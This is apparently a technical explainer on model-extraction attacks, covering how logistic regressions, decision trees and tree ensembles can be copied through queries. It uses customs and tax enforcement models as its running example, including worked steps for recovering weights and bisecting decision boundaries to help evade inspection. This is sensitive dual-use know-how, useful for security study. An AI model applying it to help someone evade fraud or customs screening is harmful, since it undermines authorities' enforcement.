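# Model extraction through prediction APIs and the copying of enforcement models used by authorities

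## What model extraction is and why enforcement models are a special case

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The attacker cannot see inside the model. They submit inputs, record what comes back, and use the recorded pairs to build a second model that behaves like the first. The usual starting point is the work of Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who copied models running on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML and found that the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried. (They had trained the originals themselves, so they took nobody's property.)

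The definition has changed little since. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes the attack as cloning a deployed model through repeated queries, and adds that the attacker can then study the copy offline, without the original's access controls and usage limits. There are other ways to extract a hidden model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), for instance, has a separate class for side-channel attacks, which use physical traces such as a processor's power consumption. Queries require no access to the hardware, so they are the natural method for people who encounter a model only when it is used on them.

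Customs offices, tax administrations, police forces and border agencies use models to choose whom or what to inspect, audit, stop or investigate. These enforcement models use the same mathematics as commercial credit scorers or spam filters, but people copy them for different reasons, and the copies do different harm.

### Models, prediction APIs and a customs example

A model is a function f that takes an input x, which is a list of features, and returns an output. For a customs model that sorts import declarations into "release" and "inspect", the features are the fields of the declaration. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (2023), a paper on credit scoring with language models, prints one record from a customs fraud dataset with 20 such fields, including codes for the importer and the seller, commodity code 440890, Belgium as the country of both departure and origin, a tax rate of zero,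 a net mass of 108.0 and an item price of 372,254.4. Some of these features, such as the country of origin, are categorical, which means that they take one of a fixed set of values. Others, such as mass and price, are continuous.

The model may return a score, such as a 0.83 probability that the declaration is false, or only a label, either "release" or "inspect". A cut-off turns scores into labels. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes.

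A prediction API accepts an input and returns a model's output without revealing the model. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that the commercial APIs of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores along with the labels, and also answered queries with some of the features missing. No customs office offers traders such an API, but the clearance process is one in a loose sense, since a trader submits a declaration and the office then releases or inspects the goods.

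The Dutch Algorithm Register, the government's public catalogue of algorithms, has an entry titled *Detecting tax risks in customs declarations*. *Detecting tax risks in customs declarations* describes a system that applies if-then-else rules to the declaration fields. A match sends the declaration to a customs officer, who decides whether to approve it or start a check. An importer therefore sees the officer's decision and has to guess the model's label. Most customs offices inspect only a small share of imports, perhaps 1 to 5%, and where a model ranks declarations by score, the cut-off also depends on how many officers are free and what else arrived that day. The same declaration could then be inspected on Monday and released on Friday, whereas the function f in the textbook attack always gives the same output for the same input.

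### What counts as a successful copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) set out three standards of success in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Here, f is the target model, g is the copy, and y is the true answer, in this case whether the declaration is false.

- Accuracy is the probability that g(x) = y, for inputs x drawn from the real task.
- Fidelity is the probability that g(x) = f(x), for inputs drawn from whatever distribution the attacker cares about. Where the target model is wrong, a faithful copy is wrong too.
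- Functional equivalence means that g(x) = f(x) for every possible input.

In general, querying a model allows at most a functionally equivalent copy. Jagielski and colleagues point out that two neural networks with different internal weights can produce identical outputs, and no amount of querying can tell such networks apart.

One copy of a model can have higher accuracy but lower fidelity than another. Suppose the customs model is right about 900 of 1,000 declarations. One copy differs from it on just 10, all of which the customs model got right, so the copy has 99% fidelity and 89% accuracy. A second copy differs on 120, correcting 70 of the customs model's mistakes and adding 50 of its own. It has only 88% fidelity, but its 92% accuracy is higher than the original's 90%.

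Which copy is more useful depends on the attacker's goal. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) argue in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* that a thief who wants to stop paying for a service should prefer accuracy, while an attacker gathering information for a further attack on the original should prefer fidelity. The customs case shows the difference more clearly than their own examples. A firm hoping to sell fraud-detection software would want the more accurate copy. A smuggler has no use for accuracy, because he already knows whether his declaration is false. He needs to know whether the customs model will flag it, so he wants a copy that reproduces the model's mistakes, especially the false declarations it releases.

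### Test error and uniform error

Fidelity depends on the inputs over which one measures it. Tramèr and colleagues used two measures. Test error is the share of disagreements over a set D of realistic inputs, like those on which the owner trained the model:

R_test(f, g) = (1/|D|) × Σ d(f(x), g(x)), summed over the x in D.

Here d is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ. Uniform error, R_unif, has the same formula, but the sum runs over inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole feature space, including inputs that would be implausible as real cases. A sample of 10,000 gave stable estimates. For comparisons of scores instead of labels, d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the target model puts 0.90 on "inspect" and 0.10 on "release", and the copy puts 0.70 and 0.30, the distance is 0.20, although the labels agree. They report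 one minus the error as "extraction accuracy". The name is slightly misleading, because the quantity measures fidelity and doesn't depend on the true answer y.

A toy version of the customs model shows how much the two errors can differ. It has two features, a price between €0 and €100 per kilogram and a weight between 0 and 100 tonnes. It flags for inspection any consignment that is priced under €20 per kilogram or weighs over 50 tonnes.

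Suppose first that a copy reproduces the price rule but lacks the weight rule. It disagrees with the target on heavy consignments priced at €20 or more. These cover half of the weight range and four fifths of the price range, so the uniform error is 40%. If only one real declaration in a hundred is for such a consignment, the test error is 1%.

Now suppose a copy has both rules but sets the price threshold at €22. The disagreement shrinks to a strip €2 wide across the lighter half of the space, and the uniform error is 1%. But traders' declarations may well be concentrated in that strip. If 30% of real declarations fall there, the test error is 30%.

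The direction of a disagreement matters to a smuggler, but neither measure records it. The copy with the misplaced threshold is wrong about nearly a third of real declarations, but it errs only towards caution, so the target releases everything that the copy releases. The copy without the weight rule has a test error of 1%, but anyone who relied on it to ship heavy cargo would be inspected.

The gap also appears in real models. One of the decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues copied was built to spot spam. A decision tree sorts inputs through a branching series of questions. One version of their attack produced a copy that agreed with the spam tree on 100.00% of uniform inputs but only 87.20% of realistic ones. The branches the attack missed must have covered almost none of the feature space but about an eighth of the real messages. For a tree built on a survey about steak, agreement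 was higher on realistic inputs (92.45%) than on uniform ones (86.40%).

An evader's inputs are real declarations with a few fields altered, and they tend to lie close to the decision boundary. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the same extraction of an image classifier with different random elements in the training and measured how often the resulting models agreed with each other. They agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to mislead the target, and 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. It is unclear how well these figures for a neural network carry over to customs, and a model with a handful of rules should be easier to copy faithfully. But they are a reason to doubt that a copy with a low test error is good enough for evasion.

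### Direct and indirect queries

So far the attacker has been free to choose x. Tramèr and colleagues call this a direct query. In an indirect query, the attacker submits a raw input M, and a preprocessing step ex turns it into features for the model. The attacker sees f(ex(M)) and may not know what ex does.

In the toy model, ex might divide the declared value by the declared weight. A consignment of 100 kilograms at €2,000 and one of 200 kilograms at €4,000 would both give €20 per kilogram. Preprocessing is generally many-to-one, so different inputs can be indistinguishable to the model, and an attacker who varies the wrong field learns nothing from the query. This obstacle is not always serious. Amazon's service by default replaced each number with the interval it fell into, but Tramèr and colleagues worked out the intervals from the service's answers before they copied the model.

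Queries to an enforcement model are almost always indirect. An importer fills in a form but cannot set the model's features directly. Some features may not come from the form at all. According to the Dutch register entry, companies that customs regards as known and reliable undergo fewer checks. If a company's record is among the features, an attacker cannot vary it by changing what they enter on the form.

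### Why anyone would want a copy

Tramèr and colleagues name three motives for extraction: avoiding fees, learning about the training data, and preparing evasion.

Avoiding fees was the motive most closely tied to the services that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Google let a model's owner charge other users for predictions, at a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and a customer with many queries to make could save money by copying the model first. The provider could lose money if it had counted on later prediction fees to cover the cost of training. The second motive is to learn about the training data. A model can leak information about the records it was trained on, and many of the methods for exploiting such leaks work better on a copy that the attacker holds than through an API. The third motive, evading detection, applies wherever a model is used to catch someone. Tramèr and colleagues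 trace work on evading spam and fraud detectors back to a 2005 study by Lowd and Meek, so this motive is older than the commercial services.

The first motive, saving on query fees, doesn't apply to an enforcement model, since nobody pays customs by the query for a risk assessment. The second still applies, because the training data may include other firms' declarations and the results of past inspections, which a competitor might want to see. Exposing that data would do real harm, but the model would still be as good at finding fraud as before. Evasion is the main concern because it would make the model worse at finding fraud.

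An enforcement model differs from a commercial one because its value depends on keeping it secret from the people it screens. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to the attack, lists a commercial owner's losses as intellectual property, revenue and competitive advantage. These losses all come from a rival having the model, and the owner's copy still predicts as well as it did before the theft. A customs office could give its model to another country's customs service and lose nothing, provided that service kept it secret, but the model would become less useful once importers learned the rule. Tramèr and colleagues write that for spam or fraud detection, a model's confidentiality is "critical to its utility".

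*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes how a fraud detection model loses its value. Fraudulent users observe the system's decisions and adapt to them, which the paper calls adversarial drift. A customs model that has learned to associate low prices with fraud stops working once fraudsters declare higher prices, and officers who follow it keep inspecting honest, low-priced consignments. The office may be slow to notice, because a consignment released unopened produces no evidence that its declaration was false. Many customs offices inspect a small random sample of imports to detect new kinds of fraud, which gives them some chance of seeing the change.

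Standard classifications of attacks do not show this connection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists model extraction under privacy compromises and evasion under integrity violations. That is reasonable for a company whose model is a trade secret, but for an authority, extraction matters mainly as preparation for evasion. RAND also mentions this use, describing the stolen copy as a "training range" where attackers look for weaknesses before they approach the original.

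An enforcement model can still be useful once people know how it works. An importer who learns that low declared prices attract inspections, and so starts declaring the true price, is complying with the law, as customs wanted. The damage comes from evasion in the strict sense, in which people change the model's inputs but continue the prohibited conduct. How much evasion a rule encourages depends on how easily someone can change the features it uses without changing the conduct.

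An evader also may not need a copy. Tramèr and colleagues remark that extraction seems to be harder than evasion, and that both theory and experiment support this. A copy has to match the target model over a whole range of inputs, whereas a smuggler with one cargo needs only one declaration that the model classifies as "release". An authority could therefore make its model very hard to copy without stopping people from evading it.

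## Recovering a model exactly from its scores

A label shows an attacker which side of the decision boundary an input lies on. A score reveals more because the model calculates it from its internal numbers, and for some kinds of model an attacker can work backwards from the score to the model. Tramèr and colleagues found two ways to do this. Logistic regressions and neural networks compute the score with a smooth formula, so the attacker can treat each score as an equation and solve for the formula's unknown constants. Decision trees have no such formula, but the score often identifies the branch that an input followed, so the attacker can map the tree branch by branch.

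### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard model for two-way decisions. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and an intercept, and converts the total into a probability. With d features,

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any total t into a number between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the d weights and the intercept β. The sigmoid seems to be in the way, since it makes the score a curved function of the features. But it contains no unknowns, and anyone can invert it. If p is the score, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rearranges to e^(−t) = (1 − p)/p, and taking logarithms gives

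ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β.

The attacker can compute the left side from the score, and the right side is linear in the unknowns. Each query therefore yields one linear equation, and d + 1 equations determine the d + 1 unknowns if none of them follows from the others. With fewer equations, infinitely many sets of weights fit all the answers.

Suppose a customs model has three features, with weights 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, and an intercept of −2. The attacker knows only the number of features and submits four inputs.

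| Query | Score p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 | β = −2.0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.3100 | −0.8 | w₁ + β = −0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.0573 | −2.8 | w₂ + β = −2.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₃ + β = −1.5 |

The first query gives the intercept. Subtracting it from the other three totals gives w₁ = −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, w₂ = −2.8 + 2 = −0.8 and w₃ = −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, which is the whole model. The attacker can now work out that (1, 1, 1) would score 0.25 without submitting it. (Had the model rounded its scores to two decimals, w₂ would have come out as −0.76.)

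The method doesn't depend on these four inputs, which only make the arithmetic easier. Four random inputs would almost certainly work too, but four that differ only in the first feature would not, because they don't reveal w₂ or w₃. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in a single batch. For an enforcement model, the queries need not look odd, because four ordinary declarations reveal as much as four artificial ones if they vary enough.

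An attacker who cannot vary a feature can recover only part of the model. Suppose the third feature is a company's compliance record, which equals 1 on everything the company declares. Then w₃ and β appear only as a sum. The company can recover the weights 1.2 and −0.8 and a combined constant of −1.5, but it cannot tell how much of that constant comes from its record. Its copy is exact for its own consignments but may be badly wrong for another firm's.

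The scores also don't reveal the cut-off, which a customs office may change from day to day. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags a consignment when the total t exceeds 0, and with a cut-off of 0.7, when t exceeds about 0.85. Changing the cut-off shifts the boundary without changing its direction, so someone who knows the weights can still rank consignments from safest to riskiest and has only the cut-off left to guess.

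Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of six two-class datasets and recovered every one from d + 1 queries, where d is the number of features. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on all test inputs and all uniformly sampled inputs, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data. The income model, trained on a random 70% of 48,842 personal records, has 108 features and therefore takes 109 queries.

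The number of features the model uses, d, can be far larger than the number of fields on a form. Logistic regression takes numerical inputs, so developers usually convert a categorical field with k possible values into k yes-or-no features, which is called one-hot encoding. A country field with 200 possible values would add about 200 unknown weights, and a commodity code with 5,000 possible values would add about 5,000. Copying a whole customs model of this kind could take thousands of queries, but an importer who ships three kinds of goods from two countries needs only a handful of those weights.

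### More classes and small neural networks

Some models choose among more than two outcomes, such as "release", "check the documents" and "open the container". A multiclass logistic regression has a separate set of weights and a separate intercept for each of its c classes, so it has c(d + 1) unknowns. In the softmax version, the model computes a total tᵢ for each class i and returns the probabilities

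pᵢ = e^(tᵢ) / (e^(t₁) + … + e^(t_c)).

Tramèr and colleagues treated these as non-linear equations and solved them by optimisation. The attacker guesses the weights, calculates the probabilities they would produce for the inputs already submitted, compares these with the target's answers, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. This is almost the same as ordinary training, so existing software needs little adaptation. With a small penalty on large weights, the problem has a single best solution, and the search cannot get stuck at a worse one.

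Their main example predicts which of five racial categories a person belongs to from 105 features, which makes 5 × 106 = 530 unknowns. With 265 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. With 530, it agreed on all of them, and the solver took about three seconds on a laptop. The softmax version needs even fewer queries in principle. The logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ equals tᵢ − tⱼ, which is linear in the weights, so 106 independent queries with precise scores would determine every difference between classes, and the probabilities depend only on those differences.

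A model's size alone does little to prevent extraction. The largest softmax model in the paper recognises the faces of 40 people and has 412,160 unknowns. With 41,216 queries, one for every ten unknowns, the attack produced a copy whose probabilities were off by roughly 0.001.

A small neural network adds a hidden layer between the features and the output. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted total of the features and passes it through a curved function, and the output layer uses the results. With 20 hidden units, the five-class model has 20 × 106 weights and intercepts in the first stage and 5 × 21 in the second, or 2,225 unknowns. Optimisation still works, but there is no longer a single best solution that the search is sure to reach, so extra queries help guide the search.

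| Queries | Queries per unknown | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

One query for every two unknowns is enough to achieve most of the agreement between the copy and the original. Across all the multiclass datasets, copying networks of this size took an average of 5,410 queries for agreement above 99.9%, and ten times as many for copies that matched the original on every tested input.

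In these experiments the attackers knew what type of model they were copying. An attacker who doesn't know can fit a copy of each likely type and check it against answers held back for the purpose. The same answers serve for every attempt, so wrong guesses take more computing time but no extra queries. An attacker can also fit a large neural network without knowing the target's type, since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on the 530-parameter softmax model, using a network with 111,005 parameters and 5,300 queries, and reached 99.5% agreement on labels. That took ten times as many queries as when the type was known, and agreement was half a percentage point lower. For many purposes those differences are small, which suggests that an authority gains little by concealing only the type of its model.

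### Working out the preprocessing

The algebra above assumes direct queries, but Tramèr and colleagues could make only indirect ones to Amazon's machine-learning service. By default, the service one-hot encoded categorical fields and sorted numerical ones into intervals, or bins, each holding an equal share of the training data. A price of €17 might become "yes" for the bin from €12 to €20 and "no" for all the others.

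Binning is visible in the scores, because when the attacker changes only the price, the score stays flat within a bin and jumps at its edge. Suppose prices run from €0 to €100, with one edge at €20. The scores at €0 and €100 differ, so there must be an edge between them. The score at €50 matches the one at €100, so the edge is below €50. The score at €25 also matches, but the score at €12.50 doesn't, so the edge lies between €12.50 and €25. After 17 halvings the attacker knows it to within a tenth of a cent. If there are several edges, the attacker repeats the search in every stretch whose two ends give different scores. The edges also reveal how the training data was distributed.

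Once the attacker knows the bins, they can apply the same transformation themselves and solve for the weights as before. They cannot switch the yes-or-no features on and off independently to simplify the equations, because a price falls into exactly one bin, but Amazon's treatment of missing fields gave them another way. When a query omitted a field, the service set all the features derived from it to zero, so a query with only one field filled in gave an equation with one unknown weight.

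An attacker can ignore some other transformations. If the model rescales prices from 0–100 to a range between −1 and 1, its score is still a logistic function of the raw price, with a different weight and intercept. The attacker can solve for these without knowing about the rescaling. Ratios are harder. In the earlier customs example, where preprocessing divides value by weight, an attacker would have to notice that doubling both leaves the score unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues did not analyse features that combine several fields or are derived from text, although they thought attackers could easily work these out too.

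They extracted four models from Amazon, all of which they had trained in their own accounts. The price was $0.0001 per query.

| Model | Preprocessing | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial, 2 features) | Bins | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Iris (flowers, 4 features) | Bins | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Digits (handwriting, 64 features) | None | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Adult (income) | Bins and one-hot encoding | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |

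Each copy matched its original on every tested input. Without bins, a model with two features would have taken three queries to copy, but with them it took 278. The Digits model had 64 features and ten classes, so it had 650 unknowns and took exactly 650 queries. Binning meant that the small models took many times more queries to copy, but the most expensive copy still cost only 15 cents.

Amazon did not document all of its processing, so the researchers guessed at the rest, tried an extraction with each guess, and kept the guess that worked. An outsider could use the same trial and error on an authority's undocumented system if it returned scores.

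### Following the paths of a decision tree

Each question in a decision tree tests one feature, and the answers lead the input to an end point, or leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score. The score usually reflects how the training records at that leaf were divided between the classes, so there is no formula to invert. But two leaves rarely have exactly the same mix of records. BigML reported scores to five decimals, and in many of its trees nearly every leaf had a different combination of label and score, so the combination works as an identifier for the leaf. An attacker who sees "inspect, 0.73184" twice can be fairly confident that both inputs reached the same leaf.

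Tramèr and colleagues explain their path-finding attack with a tree that has two features, Size (between 0 and 100) and Color. The attacker begins with an arbitrary input, Size 50 and Color red, and gets back the identifier of leaf 2. The attacker then tries to find out which inputs lead to that leaf.

For a continuous feature such as Size, the attacker runs a line search. They keep Color at red and submit Sizes 0 and 100, which lead to leaves 1 and 5. Since neither is leaf 2, the tree must test Size on the path to leaf 2. The attacker then repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 50, and then the range from 50 to 100, to find the thresholds at 40 and 60. Red inputs reach leaf 2 if their Size is above 40 and no higher than 60. At a precision of 0.001, each threshold takes about 16 queries to find.

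The halving works because a tree tests Size only against thresholds, so for a given Color, the Sizes that lead to one leaf form an unbroken interval. If both ends of a range return the same identifier, every Size between them leads to the same leaf, and the attacker can skip the range.

A categorical feature such as Color has no order to exploit, so the attacker tries every value. With Size at 50, only red leads to leaf 2. Blue and green each lead to a leaf of their own, and yellow and orange share one. The attacker now has the complete condition for leaf 2 and a list of inputs that lead elsewhere: red at Sizes 40 and 100, and blue, green and yellow at Size 50. The attacker starts another round from each of these inputs, and the attack ends when no input on the list leads to a new leaf.

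The search finds every leaf as long as no two leaves share an identifier. Suppose the attack ended with a leaf missing. Among the leaves it visited, take the one whose path from the top of the tree matches the missing leaf's path for longest. The two paths separate at a test of some feature. The attacker varied that feature when they visited the leaf, so they would have found an input that goes the other way at that test. That input would have led them to a leaf whose path matches the missing leaf's path for even longer, which contradicts the choice of leaf.

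The cost has an upper bound. For a tree with m leaves, d_cat categorical features with k values each, and d_cont continuous features with range b, searched to precision ε, the number of queries is at most of the order of

m × (d_cat × k + d_cont × m × log₂(b/ε)).

The attacker visits each leaf once, tries the k values of every categorical feature there, and searches along every continuous feature, which can have up to m thresholds. Both the number of visits and the number of thresholds per search can grow with the number of leaves, so large trees with many continuous features take many queries to extract.

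An attacker who can leave features out of a query needs fewer queries to extract a tree. In BigML's trees, every node had its own output, including the nodes in the middle, and a query that left out the feature a node tests stopped there and returned that node's output. This output identifies the node, so the attacker can recover the tree from the top down. An empty query returns the first node's output. The attacker then fills in one feature at a time, and only the feature that the first node tests will move the query to a different node. If that feature is Size, filling in only Color changes nothing. After finding the thresholds for this test, the attacker repeats the process on the nodes below. BigML's responses also listed the features on the path, so the attacker could see which feature a node tested.

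Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight public trees that BigML users had built. They downloaded the trees and queried them locally, discarding any information that the online service would have withheld.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries (complete only) | Test agreement | Queries (incomplete allowed) | Test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100.00% | 29,609 | 100.00% |
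| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100.00% |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% | 2,752 | 100.00% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13% | 4,081 | 99.81% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100.00% | 1,150 | 100.00% |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100.00% | 1,788 | 100.00% |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100.00% | 7,390 | 100.00% |

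The tree with the most leaves, "IRS Tax Patterns", uses administrative tax records to predict which US state they come from. Despite its name, it has no role in choosing whom to audit. Copying a tree like this, with a few hundred leaves and built on tax data, can take about 318 queries per leaf without incomplete queries and 93 with them.

Trees whose leaves all had different identifiers were copied perfectly by both versions, and duplicates explain most of the failures elsewhere.

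In the Size and Color example, if the leaves on either side of Size 60 had the same label and score, the answers at 50 and 100 would match, and the attacker would mistake the two leaves for one and miss the threshold. Rounding the scores creates more such duplicates. The steak tree has 193 leaves but only 28 identifiers, and the version limited to complete queries used few queries on it because it overlooked so many leaves. Incomplete queries helped even on this tree, and on the other seven they cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.5 to 4.3.

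Medical Cover and Bitcoin Price are regression trees, which predict an amount instead of a class. Two leaves rarely predict the same amount, so regression trees are especially exposed to extraction. If a tax office used a tree to estimate how much extra tax an audit would raise, and returned the estimate, that estimate alone would identify nearly every leaf.

In their live tests on BigML, the researchers again used models from their own accounts. They set up the German Credit tree as a black box and extracted it from a second account, using 1,150 queries over about ten and a half minutes. Extracting the steak tree took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for BigML, which took half a second to answer each query.

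A more recent test shows how much the attack depends on the scores. Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, trained ten trees on BigML with its default settings and ran the path-finding attack on them with neither scores nor incomplete queries. They repeated it at increasingly fine precision until the copy was perfect, stopped improving, or took more than an hour. On the eight classification trees, agreement ranged from 95% to 54%, the latter close to chance for a two-way decision. This is expected because a tree with two classes and no scores has only two identifiers for all its leaves. Adding the scores back considerably increased agreement and reduced the number of queries.

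The two regression trees had a distinct output at each leaf, so both should have been easy to copy. The attack copied one perfectly with 28,088 queries, but ran out of time on the other and reached only 3% agreement. The second tree had 235 leaves and 144 features, against 158 and 25 for the first, and by the formula above its worst case is about 13 times as large. Size can therefore protect a tree even when every leaf has its own identifier, although an attacker could run for longer than the experiment's one-hour limit.

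*BarkBeetle* (2025), another paper on stealing decision trees, lists three weaknesses of earlier attacks: they rely on detailed outputs, they need many queries, and they miss cases where a tree tests the same feature repeatedly along one path. The third weakness hardly matters to an evader, because a copy that merges two tests of the price into one still gives the same answer for every price.

### Random forests and gradient boosting

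Models for detecting fraud in tabular data often combine many decision trees into an ensemble. A random forest trains its trees independently on random samples of the data and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting trains them in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds their outputs. An ensemble can be much more accurate than a single tree. In an example from *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), one tree explained 28% of the variation in household income, and 500 boosted trees explained 55%.

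Tramèr and colleagues did not test ensembles, but they suspected that ensembles would be more resistant and that an attacker would get only a coarse approximation. There are good reasons to think so, at least when the attacker wants an exact copy. An ensemble's score mixes the outputs of all its trees, so it doesn't identify a leaf in any one of them. If a forest of 100 trees reports the share that voted "inspect", it can return only 101 scores, however many leaves it has. The 500-tree ensemble in the income example, with each tree up to six tests deep, can contain up to 32,000 separate rules.

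An attacker could in theory treat a whole ensemble as one large tree, since any forest or boosted model has an equivalent single tree, as Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) note in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*. But that tree can be too large to extract in practice. They compare the worst case to a chessboard whose labels alternate from square to square. The attacker has to examine every square, and the number of squares is the number of rows times the number of columns. Each additional feature multiplies the number of cells again. An ensemble with ten features and 20 thresholds on each has only 200 thresholds, but they can divide the feature space into 21¹⁰ cells, or about 17 trillion.

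Real ensembles are unlikely to be that irregular, and an attacker with scores can sometimes avoid the problem. If every tree in a boosted model makes just one test, and the model converts its total into a probability with the sigmoid, the attacker can undo that conversion, as with logistic regression, to get a sum with a separate part for each feature. They can then vary one feature at a time and record where the total jumps and by how much. With 200 thresholds and about 17 queries for each, that takes roughly 3,400 queries instead of 17 trillion. The method fails for deeper trees, where the effect of the price may depend on the weight and the country of origin. How hard a boosted model is to extract therefore depends heavily on how its trees combine features, and the number of trees is a poor guide.

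Khouna and colleagues have an algorithm that copies forests and boosted models exactly, but it requires the target to return a demanding kind of counterfactual explanation.

Approximate copies are much easier to get than exact ones. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied random forests trained on six public datasets, with a limit of 1,000 queries for five of them and 100 for the smallest. Their attacker has a modest sample of realistic data and knows that the target is a forest. The attack first mixes and alters a few real inputs of each class to reach new parts of the feature space. It then takes pairs of inputs with different labels and halves the distance between them eight times to find points close to the decision boundary. The remaining queries change one feature at a time to just above or below a quartile of the sample data. Finally, the attacker trains a new forest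 on the labels. The attack uses the scores only to filter some of the queries, so it is close to a label-only attack.

The copies agreed with their targets on 73.4% to 91.3% of held-out inputs. Choosing queries carefully helped a lot on some datasets and not at all on others. For a forest that distinguishes 17 kinds of crop, it raised agreement to 91.3%, from 64.3% with a simpler search. On the smallest dataset, the simpler search did slightly better.

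Magara and colleagues ran the same attack on single decision trees. Surprisingly, the forests were easier to approximate on four of the six datasets, and average agreement was about 83% for forests and 75% for trees. This is plausibly because training a single tree is unstable. A slightly different set of examples can change the first test and everything below it, so a tree trained on the attacker's queries may look quite unlike the target. A forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees. Ensembles may therefore be easier than single trees to copy roughly, but harder to copy exactly. The experiments did not test whether this also holds for gradient boosting.

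These percentages are hard to apply to customs. Agreement of 91.3% on 17 equally common crops is far better than chance. But if a customs model flags 5% of consignments, a copy that always answers "release" has a fidelity of 95% and is useless to a smuggler. A copy with 91.3% fidelity gets 87 of every 1,000 consignments wrong, and those errors could include all 50 that the model flags. An evader would need to know how often the model flags a consignment that the copy releases, and overall agreement doesn't measure that.

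## Extraction when only the decision is returned

If a system returns only "inspect" or "release", each query yields at most one bit of information. There are at most 2^q sequences of answers to q queries, and each sequence leads the attacker to one copy, so q queries can distinguish at most 2^q models. An attacker therefore needs at least log₂ N queries to single out one of N possible models, regardless of how they choose the inputs or how much computing power they have.

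A linear model flags an input if w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β is greater than zero. Logistic regression becomes such a model if the owner withholds the scores and keeps the cut-off fixed. If the owner stores each weight and the intercept in 16 bits, a model with three features has four stored numbers and 2⁶⁴ possible settings, so the attacker needs about 64 labels, whereas four precise scores would be enough. For the income model that Tramèr and colleagues copied with 109 scores, the limit is about 1,744 labels. The exact minimum is slightly lower because some settings give identical labels. For example, doubling all the weights and the intercept doesn't move the decision boundary. An attacker who only wants a rough copy also needs fewer bits per weight.

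Many labels carry less than one bit. If a customs office releases 95% of declarations, an attacker can guess most of the answers in advance, and the label of a typical declaration carries at most 0.29 bits on average. At that rate, collecting 1,744 bits takes more than 6,000 declarations. An attacker learns more from inputs for which both answers are about equally likely, and label-only attacks are largely methods for finding such inputs.

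### Finding a linear boundary by bisection

The classic method comes from *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). The earlier customs model serves as an example again. It has weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5 and an intercept of −2, and it flags any total above zero. All three features are continuous, and the attacker sees only labels.

1. The attacker finds one flagged input, say (4, 0, 0), and one that the model releases, say (0, 1, 0).
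2. They turn the flagged input into the other one, a feature at a time, until the label changes. Here it changes at the first step, because the model releases (0, 0, 0). The first feature must therefore have a weight other than zero, and the weight must be positive, since the higher value was the flagged one.
3. They bisect between 0 and 4 on that feature. The model flags 2, releases 1, releases 1.5 and flags 1.75. After 12 halvings the attacker knows to within 0.001 that the boundary is at 1.667.
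4. They set the first weight to 1, which is allowed because the labels don't depend on the scale of the weights. Then they step back by one unit to (0.667, 0, 0). On the attacker's scale, this input is one unit short of the boundary.
5. For each remaining feature, they look for the change that makes up the missing unit. They try larger and larger steps in both directions until the label changes, and then bisect. The second feature reaches the boundary at −1.5, so its weight is 1/(−1.5) = −0.667. The third reaches it at 2.4, so its weight is 1/2.4 = 0.417.

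The boundary point from the third step also gives the intercept, −1.667. The attacker's copy is x₁ − 0.667x₂ + 0.417x₃ − 1.667, which is the original divided by 1.2. Building the copy takes about 45 labels, compared with four scores. The attacker cannot recover the probabilities, but the copy ranks declarations in the same order as the original.

Bisection is efficient because each query halves the remaining range and so yields close to one bit of information. Doubling the precision of a weight takes only one more query. Lowd and Meek show that a fine enough search recovers the weights exactly if the attacker knows how many digits the owner uses to store them.

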